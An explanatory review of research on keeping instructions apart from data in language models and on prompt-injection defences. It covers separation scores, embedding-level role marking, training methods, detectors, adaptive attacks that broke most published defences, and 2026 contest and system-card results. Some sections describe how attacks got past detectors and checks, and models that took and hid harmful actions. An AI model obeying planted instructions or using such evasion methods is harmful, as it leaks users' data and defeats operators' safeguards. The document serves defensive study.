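A model trained to give the right outputs may learn to do so without keeping track of who wrote what. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, which means training the finished model further, on about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be read as data or as an instruction. For instance, the system prompt was an instruction to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The right output was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question.

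The fine-tuned model resisted 90% of one set of attacks on a password checker, up from 10%. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's outputs hardly changed. It had learned to obey certain kinds of tasks, such as grammar checking, wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed that shortcut, and resistance to a harder set of attacks rose from 33% to 72%.

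But the improved model used another shortcut, treating the text nearest the start as privileged and everything after it as equal. It failed much more often when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the key instruction in the system prompt. In one test, its accuracy dropped from 100% to below 50%. Inserting empty tokens, or changing only the position numbers that the model receives with each token, had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues later used probes to show the same tendency. The later text appeared, the less the model perceived it as a system prompt, and adding system tags made no difference. This matters for long contexts, where an instruction can be far from the start.

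Wang and colleagues left a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system and user text to give the model a better cue for telling them apart. With the original training data, resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 33% to 62%, but resistance to attempts to take over the task rose only from 33% to 37%.

They also tested a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. Each system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers added a sentence, from either the user or the operator, telling it to ignore that restriction. A model that tracks roles should refuse when the sentence comes from the user and be more likely to comply when it comes from the operator. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the operator. The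 fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively, so it refused more often overall but distinguished less between the two roles.

Newer models also make the opposite mistake, treating a user's own words as part of a document. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models a passage to edit, with a casual remark by the user on the line below it. Claude Opus 4.8 worked the remark into the edited passage in 19% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 32%. Some of these errors are understandable because nothing marked where the passage ended. With explicit markers around the passage, the rates were still 2% and 12%. They fell to zero for both models when the prompt also included an instruction to leave out any text outside the markers.

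### Putting a number on separation

To compare models, researchers need a definition of what it means to keep instructions and data apart. Zverev and colleagues treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Let *s* be a task, *d* some data, and *x* a probe, here meaning a short extra instruction. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

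where D measures how different two distributions of outputs are, and E is the average over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. If a model simply joins its two inputs together, moving *x* from one to the other changes nothing, and the score is zero. The formula has a gap, though. A model that obeyed everything in the data and ignored its instructions would also get a high score, because the two outputs would differ.

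The empirical score, which is the version actually computed, closes the gap. Each probe has a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a product review, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears, the model has answered the probe. Among the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, the empirical score is the share that it does not answer when they are in the data. A second number, utility, is how often the model answers probes in the instructions, where it should answer them.

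The dataset, called SEP, has 9,160 cases. These results are for models from 2024, with utility in brackets:

| Model | Separation, no defence | With the best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% (83%) | 95% (97%) | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% (79%) | 90% (83%) | not tested |
| Llama-3 8B | 31% (86%) | 50% (74%) | 98% (52%) |
| Gemma-2B | 73% (37%) | 92% (15%) | 95% (30%) |
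| Average of seven open models | 38% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 96% (50%) |

The first column understates how well the models can separate instructions from data. They had no separate input for data, so it was put in the user's message, where models are supposed to follow instructions. GPT-4's improvement with a better prompt shows how much this matters, although GPT-4 also helped write the dataset, which may have given it an advantage. Even at 95%, it answered hundreds of probes that it had been told to treat as data.

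Fine-tuning gave high separation on every open model, but average utility fell from 68% to 50%. A model can get a good separation score partly by becoming worse at following instructions in general, so the score should be read alongside utility. The probes are also harmless questions, so a low score means that a model has trouble telling data from instructions, but it doesn't measure how often the model would follow a harmful instruction, such as one to upload a password file.

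### Marking data inside the model

Since tags are themselves tokens, several groups have tried to attach the role to every token. *Instructional Segment Embedding (2024)*, or ISE, adds a second list of numbers to each token's embedding to mark the token's level in the hierarchy. The model learns one list for each of the four levels during fine-tuning. The application's software assigns the levels, so an attacker can't forge one by typing it.

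*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rotation instead. It leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged, but splits the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "send" in an email therefore enters the first layer as a different list of numbers from the same word in the system prompt. The rotation adds no trainable parameters, and developers can apply it to an existing model and then fine-tune.

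They fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instruction data with no attacks in it. Compared with standard models that had special tokens and a prompt to mark the data, ASIDE raised separation on SEP by 12 to 44 points with little change in utility for most models. The average attack success rates on four tests of indirect injection were:

| Test | Standard model | ISE | ASIDE |
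|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| BIPIA, code | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 51% | 36% |

Results for individual models varied widely around these averages. On the familiar StruQ attacks, ASIDE cut the rate from 47% to 8% on Qwen3 8B but only from 43% to 41% on Llama 3.1 8B. On the unfamiliar ones, Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE.

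Probes of Llama 3.1 8B suggest why ASIDE's rotation does better than ISE. With either method, a classifier could tell data tokens from instruction tokens perfectly at the start. In later layers its accuracy fell to about the standard model's level with ISE but stayed higher with ASIDE. Giving the planted instruction ordinary, unrotated embeddings, with everything else unchanged, almost doubled the rate at which the model followed it, so the rotation itself accounts for much of the protection. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations (2025)* deals with the fading signal by adding the role again at every layer. In tests on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, this improved robustness to attacks optimised with the model's own gradients by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2.

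IBM has achieved larger reductions in attack success without changing the model's architecture. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts each instruction and each piece of data in its own labelled block. A separate block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. The labels use reserved tokens, and the training data included 130,000 examples of planted instructions that the model should ignore. The success rate of attacks placed in an agent's tool results fell from 99% to 5.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 53% to 3.1% for an 8-billion-parameter one. IBM's security team then tried a wider range of indirect attacks, and 15–20% of them worked. The labels also make the context 7–15% longer. Shbita and colleagues say that the model's behaviour is learned and that nothing enforces it.

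### Whether perfect prevention is impossible

Pant and colleagues argue that this shortfall is unavoidable in current designs. The property they want is that an attacker can't change a model's decisions about refusals, tools or memory merely by rephrasing or re-encoding the same content. Write *s* for the trusted text, *u* and *u′* for two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and Y for the model's probabilities over those decisions. The requirement is

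Y(s, u) = Y(s, u′) for every such pair

Their theorem has three premises:

- Untrusted text enters the calculation that produces these decisions. In an ordinary model it does, through the attention sum.
- The model can infer where text came from only from representations that trusted and untrusted text share. If both origins are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate for that inference is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of representations. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With a TV of 0.9, for example, even a perfect classifier is wrong 5% of the time.
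- There are unlimited ways to express the same content, and training covers only some of them.

They conclude that no defence inside the shared pipeline can guarantee the property.

The proof depends mainly on its third premise, that a model can behave correctly on every training example and still fail on a new one, so training alone can't certify it. This is true of anything learned from examples, but it doesn't show that a failure exists. The conclusion that the equation "fails" for some pair of texts is therefore stronger than the argument supports. For example, a model that never calls `send_mail` fully meets the requirement for that tool, even though it has shared embeddings and gives weight to every email.

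The second premise is partly an assumption. The word "the" has the same embedding in a system prompt and an email, but in later layers the numbers at each position also depend on the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume that the two distributions still overlap there. They support this with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the distributions were only partly separated at every layer. But they used a different measure of distance, which can be small even for distributions that don't overlap at all.

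The property is also different from resistance to injection. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however phrased, would satisfy the equation. A model would violate it if a rewording changed the probability of a harmful call from one in a billion to two in a billion. The argument about finite training also applies if the goal is instead that the model never follows a planted instruction, so the conclusion about guarantees still holds.

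The theorem is less informative about practical robustness, because it gives no compliance rate and no estimate of how much work an attacker must do to find a phrasing that succeeds. In the paper's behavioural test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five attacks, though the tone and length of their replies changed. Pant and colleagues say that they are ruling out perfect prevention and that imperfect defences remain worthwhile. If a model followed one planted instruction in ten million, the theorem would still hold, but the inbox assistant would leak very little from chance encounters with such instructions.

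The missing guarantee matters more when an attacker can search for failures. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that if the separation of instructions from data is only probabilistic, an attacker can run an optimiser to look for inputs on which it fails. Failures that are rare on ordinary inputs may then be common for that attacker.

The theorem doesn't apply to designs that enforce separation, such as one in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. Pant and colleagues also name ASIDE as an early example of an exempt design, which seems too generous. An attacker can't forge ASIDE's rotation, so the model starts with reliable information about where each token came from. But attention then mixes data and instructions as before, and nothing ensures that later layers use that information. ASIDE's average attack success rates of 5% to 36%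 are what one would expect from a design that labels tokens without enforcing the separation.

### Whether separation is the right goal

All of this work assumes that a model shouldn't follow instructions in data, but users often ask agents to do so. A user may tell a coding agent to install a program by following its README file, or tell the inbox assistant to do whatever Priya asks for in her latest email. The benchmark *Harness-IF (2026)* tests whether coding agents follow rules in project files and in the descriptions of tools and skills, as well as in the user's request. Project maintainers and tool authors write many of these rules. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents (2026)* notes that agents also carry out steps suggested in a tool's error message when no other instruction applies. Users often want this. An agent that never acted on text from a file or a tool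 would be safer but much less useful.

The objection succeeds against the strict rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* accepts that a more flexible policy has to find the instructions inside the data and then decide which of them to follow. But that policy needs separation too. When the user tells the assistant to do what Priya asks in an email, the user has given some authority to that email and none to the other messages, so the assistant must keep track of which text is Priya's. If an attacker's email begins with "Priya here, from my other account", a model that identifies speakers by how they sound may give her authority to the attacker. The aim should therefore be a model that can identify where each instruction came from and whether anyone entitled to do so told it to follow that source.

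That still leaves attacks that contain no instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no instructions in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still send the money to the wrong account.

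## Training and filtering against injected instructions, and what still gets through

Developers can make a model follow planted instructions less often by changing the prompt, training the model, or adding software that looks for those instructions before the model acts on them. They can't guarantee that the model will keep instructions and data apart. These defences also don't change what the inbox assistant's tools can do, so if a planted email gets past them, the assistant can still call `send_mail`.

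### Changing the prompt

In the simplest defence, the operator adds a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to treat emails as information and ignore any instructions in them. Another method, the *sandwich*, repeats the user's request after the data, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. *Spotlighting* wraps each tool result in special markers, and the system prompt explains what the markers mean.

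An operator can add any of these to any model in an afternoon, but they only add tokens to the context, and an attacker can write text that fits in with them. For example, the attacker could claim in the third email that the assistant must forward the password message before it can summarise the mail. Repeating the request for a summary then gives the model no reason to refuse to forward it.

### Training the model

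Researchers call a ranking of sources, such as the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, an *instruction hierarchy*. Developers teach it by collecting conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and training the model to follow the higher-ranked one. For example, if the user asks for a summary and an email contains a request for a password, the model should write the summary.

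The training examples can come from a fixed set or from an attacker that keeps improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the second approach. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generates attacks, and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks.

*StruQ*, a method from 2024, puts instructions and data in separate fields and fine-tunes the model on examples with injections in the data field. The model learns to give the answer it would have given without the injection. *SecAlign* also shows the model the wrong answer. Each training example has an input *x* that contains an injection, a good response *y*⁺ that does the user's task, and a bad response *y*⁻ that does the attacker's. SecAlign uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

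loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, p₀ is the probability it assigned before training, β is a scaling constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good response and divides the probability of the bad one by 100, the loss falls to 0.46 when β is 0.1. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the good response more likely or the bad one less likely.

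Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, compared these defences on small open models. They also tested their own method, LTBD, which leaves the model unchanged and learns embeddings for four tokens that mark the start and end of the instruction and of the data. Its training loss resembles SecAlign's but leaves out p₀ and adds a term that rewards the good response directly. The results below give the success rate of the best of three standard attacks on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary writing and question-answering tasks. The figures in brackets are win rates, which measure how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo.

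| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% (31.4%) | 93.8% (37.7%) |
| Warning | 29.8% (26.2%) | 94.7% (29.0%) |
| Sandwich | 60.6% (29.7%) | 85.6% (32.3%) |
| StruQ | 0.0% (28.2%) | 0.0% (31.1%) |
| SecAlign | 0.0% (27.5%) | 1.9% (32.8%) |
| LTBD | 0.0% (31.0%) | 0.0% (41.7%) |

A warning cut the attack success rate by more than half on one model and had no effect on the other. The trained defences stopped almost all attacks, but StruQ and SecAlign made the models' ordinary answers somewhat worse. The training data also contained attacks similar to the ones they stopped. On SEP, where the planted instruction differs from case to case, attacks against SecAlign succeeded 14.7% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 35.4% of the time on a third model, Falcon3 7B. The rate for Falcon3 7B on AlpacaFarm had been 0.5%.

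Most of LTBD's effect came from the position of its four learned tokens. When Zhao and colleagues put them at the front of the prompt instead of around the instruction and the data, the attack success rate on SEP for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.4% to 33.8%. Adding the preference term to the loss reduced the rate only from 3.4% to 2.0%.

### Scanning the input and running the agent twice

A *detector* is a separate program that reads a tool result and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate is high enough, the detector withholds the text or stops the agent. Developers can add a detector without changing the main model. Many detectors are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks.

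False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about 8 web pages in a million. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean pages would catch about seven planted instructions per million pages and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Raising the threshold would cut the false alarms, but the detector would miss more attacks that look like ordinary business text.

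Some detectors give a model a small secret task to test whether the input disrupts it. *Data Sentinel* prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the input that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the input has probably redirected it, and the detector flags the input.

*MELON* detects injected instructions by checking the agent's tool calls rather than the text it reads. It runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. It then runs the agent again with the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise them. If the agent makes one of the same tool calls in the second run, the call probably came from the data. In the inbox example, the agent would try to forward the password email in both runs, even though the second run doesn't include the user's request.

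MELON requires a second run for each task and could block legitimate work. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever Priya's email says, and the assistant also does it in the second run, MELON will flag the action the user wanted.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Defences often do well in their developers' tests because those tests use old or generic attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, each with attacks designed against it. Ten defend against prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaking. For most of the 12, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

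The automated attacks all repeat the same cycle. A program proposes some attack texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to make new proposals. Nasr and colleagues used three versions:

- A search attack keeps a population of texts and asks a language model to vary the successful ones.
- A reinforcement-learning attack also updates the weights of the model that writes the texts, so that it gets better at attacking.
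- A gradient attack uses the target model's own internals to work out which changes to the text would help.

They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The results of the automated attacks on the injection defences were:

| Defence | How it works | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task | Above 95% |
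| StruQ | Fine-tunes on attacked inputs | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test task | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Stock attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and the sandwich on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. For Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained with a version of SecAlign, the reported rate had been 2%. The two jailbreak defences also did poorly, with attacks succeeding 96–100% of the time.

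The successful attacks varied with the design of the defence. Those that broke StruQ mostly imitated the system prompt, which fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models identify a speaker partly by style. Many that passed the detectors looked like routine company policy and contained nothing obviously hostile. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker redefined the user's task instead of replacing it. Against MELON, the search attack found texts that caused the harmful call in the real run but not in the second run, even when the attacker didn't know MELON was in use.

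Human attackers still did better than automated ones. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. They found 265 working attacks against spotlighting, 178 against the sandwich defence and 69 against MELON.

These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power and gave the search attack each detector's confidence score. Someone who plants text on a web page gets no such feedback. But all the detectors except Model Armor are open to anyone, so an attacker could practise on a private copy. Nasr and colleagues also take the usual view in computer security that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. They tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

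LTBD came out later, and Zhao and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attack success rate never rose above 0.48%. However, the attacker used five fixed ways of forging the markers, all of which had appeared in the training data. The result shows that the training worked on those forgeries, but not whether others would get through.

Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became robust only when they were trained against attacks optimised during training, after training against a fixed set of attacks had failed. GPT-Red also optimises attacks during training, but the resulting robustness may not extend to attacks unlike those GPT-Red generates.

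### The 2026 competition

Several AI companies and government institutes worked with the security firm Gray Swan on a public contest to test complete agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary.

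In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always concealment, so an attack failed if the agent did what the attacker wanted but told the user about it.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rate counts only attempts in which the model took the harmful action and also concealed it from the user, so the compliance rate, which counts every harmful action, was higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed only 24% of its harmful actions, which implies a compliance rate of about 2%. Actions that the model discloses can still do harm, since an email forwarded to an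 attacker has been leaked even if the assistant mentions it in its summary.

The contest gave attackers more information than they would usually have. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That seems right with respect to the attackers' knowledge, but not their skill or persistence. The attack success rate includes every attempt, even beginners' experiments and attempts that no one submitted for judging. Each attacker also had only one turn, so they couldn't react to the agent's reply within the same conversation.

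The rate also doesn't show in how many tasks an attacker could eventually succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Successful attacks on every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks. The correlation between models' attack success rates and their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

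They then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The success rate was 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL. So an attacker who starts with texts that have already worked on some model does much better than the average contestant, at least against the weaker models.

Attacks transferred mainly from strong models to weak ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on would therefore do best to develop attacks on the most robust model available. Some attacks also needed little change between tasks. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

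### Models from late 2026

Gray Swan now tests newer models on attacks collected in such contests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports the probability that at least one attack succeeds within a set number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published two days later, reports the same measure on a nearly identical set of about 1,800 attacks.

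| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

For a single attempt, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1%. The comparison between companies is approximate because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against injection, but tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Fable 5.1 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model, since the company released Fable 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

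In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests use GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also used in training, so Gray Swan's result is better evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI also built a test in which an agent on a browsing task could find a message board containing instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

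A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers train against similar ones, and a benchmark becomes harder when someone adds new attacks. In July, The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic's report had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The reported figures leave out models targeted in the recent contests, because attackers had tailored their texts to those models. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the figures show how models handle attacks written for other models.

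Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. Shade trains on 40 coding scenarios and then makes 200 attempts on each one. Against a new, stronger version, the success rates were:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded | With probes | Scenarios with any success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
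| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes are Anthropic's own detectors, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. They cut the rate for Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without probes occurred when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. This fallback happens when a classifier spots possible hacking in a request, and Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier had sorted the requests, so these may have been easier cases, and the result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 alone would have resisted the rest. The fallback is part of the product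 people use, and an attacker might even benefit from including text that triggers it, although the fallback made no clear difference on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark.

Outside coding, the rates were much lower. An attacker that Gray Swan had optimised on 14 computer-use scenarios succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) on Fable 5.1. In 110 browser scenarios, attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 2.6% of the time without safeguards. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on both the probes and a second classifier that can block tool calls. Anthropic describes its coding test as highly permissive, because the attacker practises on the same scenarios it will face. Success rates for one model ranged from 0.07% to 56.9%, so a robustness figure depends heavily on the attacker and the task.

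### Why a low rate is no guarantee

An attacker can usually try more than once, and sending another email costs almost nothing. If attempts are independent, the formula for the chance of at least one encounter also gives the chance of at least one success. At the lowest success rate in the 2026 competition, 0.5%, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. At the highest rate, 8.5%, it is about 59% after ten attempts.

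The assumption that attempts are independent is only rough, and the companies' own figures often contradict it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an older set of strong attacks. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer-use test without safeguards. The Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 rows come from Anthropic's first, weaker Shade attacker on coding tasks, with no probes.

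| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 200 | over 99% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |

The formula overestimates the average success rate because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose the 0.5% is an average over ten scenarios, one with a 5% success rate per attempt and nine that can't be broken. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker will almost certainly have broken the first scenario and none of the others. The average is then about 10% instead of 39%, but this doesn't reduce the risk to someone who runs the first system.

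An attacker can also improve their chances by reusing attacks that have worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. Once an attacker has found a text that works on Claude Opus 4.5, the chance that it works on the next identical target is far higher than 0.5%. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, each read by an AI assistant. If each assistant had an independent 0.1% chance of complying, about one would comply. If all thousand run the same model with the same prompt, the email is more likely to work on many of them or on none.

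Failed attempts can also help the defender. A service that receives 50 failed emails from one sender can block that sender before the hundredth, but only if it recognises the emails as attacks. Blocking doesn't help against an attacker who practised on a private copy of the system.

### What these defences are worth

Most planted text doesn't come from an attacker who has practised on the target. Much of what researchers have found on the web is crude or generic, and simple defences can stop a lot of it. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three such defences with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDojo. The first row below shows results for the benchmark's stock attacks, and the second for texts that an automated attacker had improved over several rounds.

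| Attack | No defence | Detector | Repeating the task | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 32.9% | 3.3% | 12.7% | 15.3% |
| Optimised | 47.8% | 4.1% | 14.9% | 18.8% |

All three more than halved the success rate of both kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 95% against markers and repetition on the same benchmark, but they used different models and an attack that could search for weaknesses in the defended system. The optimised texts here seem to have been developed without the defences in place, which is closer to what someone attacking an unfamiliar agent would face. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors, which block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to deploy, as a limited part of a wider defence.

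Lower success rates mean that fewer attacks work and that each success takes more effort. An attacker who succeeds once in ten attempts can work by hand, but one who succeeds once in a thousand needs automation, a copy of the system to practise on, or many victims. Each failed attempt against the live system also gives the defender another chance to notice. Operators get these benefits without redesigning the agent or removing any of its tools, which matters for a product people already use.

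How much these defenses help depends on the number of tasks and on who is attacking. The inbox service in the earlier example leaked four password emails a day. A detector that cut compliance with injected instructions tenfold, like the one Chen and colleagues tested, would reduce that to one leak every two or three days.

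## What happens to models and defences as the context gets longer

Many tests of these defences use inputs of a few hundred tokens. A detector that cuts compliance tenfold on a short email may do worse on a hundred-page report, and the model may respond differently to an instruction planted in the longer text. If the inbox assistant leaks data more often after 200 emails than after three, it may just have read more attacks, without being more likely to comply with each one. To find out whether length changes the compliance rate, researchers have to keep the planted text and the model the same, add only harmless text, and make sure that the model received the planted text.

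*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents, including ones that ran on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It counted only the runs in which the agent had read the planted text, so its attack success rates are close to compliance rates. In code repositories, planted text worked slightly less often in longer files, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. Agents were also harder to attack on longer tasks. Both findings compare different files or tasks, which vary in more than length.

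### The same questions with short and long contexts

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) varied the context length and kept the questions the same. The study started with 900 questions, each with a short encyclopedia passage that contained the answer. GPT-5.4-mini found the sentence with the answer, then expanded the text before and after it into passages of 1,500 to 2,000 words each, without giving the answer away. After checks, 694 questions remained, with long contexts that averaged 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens.

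Three open models answered each question with the short context and with the long one, under five stock attacks. Some attacks simply stated an instruction, some faked the end of the conversation, and one changed the subject gradually. An attack counted as successful if the model produced the output the attacker wanted. The table gives the average success rate over the five attacks, with the short context first.

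| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the data | 89.8% → 85.5% | 43.1% → 81.4% | 70.5% → 71.4% |
| Warning about malicious text | 85.9% → 87.5% | 51.1% → 80.4% | 64.7% → 59.2% |
| Markers (spotlighting) | 74.4% → 61.8% | 56.6% → 58.0% | 61.2% → 52.2% |
| Sandwich | 61.6% → 52.2% | 29.4% → 25.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% |

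Without a defence, longer contexts made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. The success rate rose by five percentage points on Llama 3.1 70B, fell by three on Qwen3 30B and stayed the same on the smallest model. Part of the reason is that two of the five attacks already succeeded more than 96% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B in short contexts, so their rates had little room to rise. On the other three attacks, the average rate rose from 53% to 61% on Llama 3.1 70B and fell from 64% to 60% on Qwen3 30B.

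The reminder and the warning became much less effective on Llama 3.1 70B as the context got longer. Phan and colleagues say that longer contexts dilute them, but there was little sign of this on the other two models. On Llama 3.2 3B, neither sentence had much effect at any length, so there was little effect to dilute. On Qwen3 30B, the reminder lowered the success rate by six points in short contexts and two in long ones, while the warning lowered it by 12 points in short contexts and 14 in long ones.

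Dilution doesn't fully explain the result on Llama 3.1 70B either. If the two-sentence reminder had merely lost its effect, attacks should have succeeded about as often as with no defence (75.5%), but they succeeded more than 80% of the time. With the plainest attack, the reminder raised the success rate in long contexts from 38% to 55%.

### A filter that keeps only relevant text

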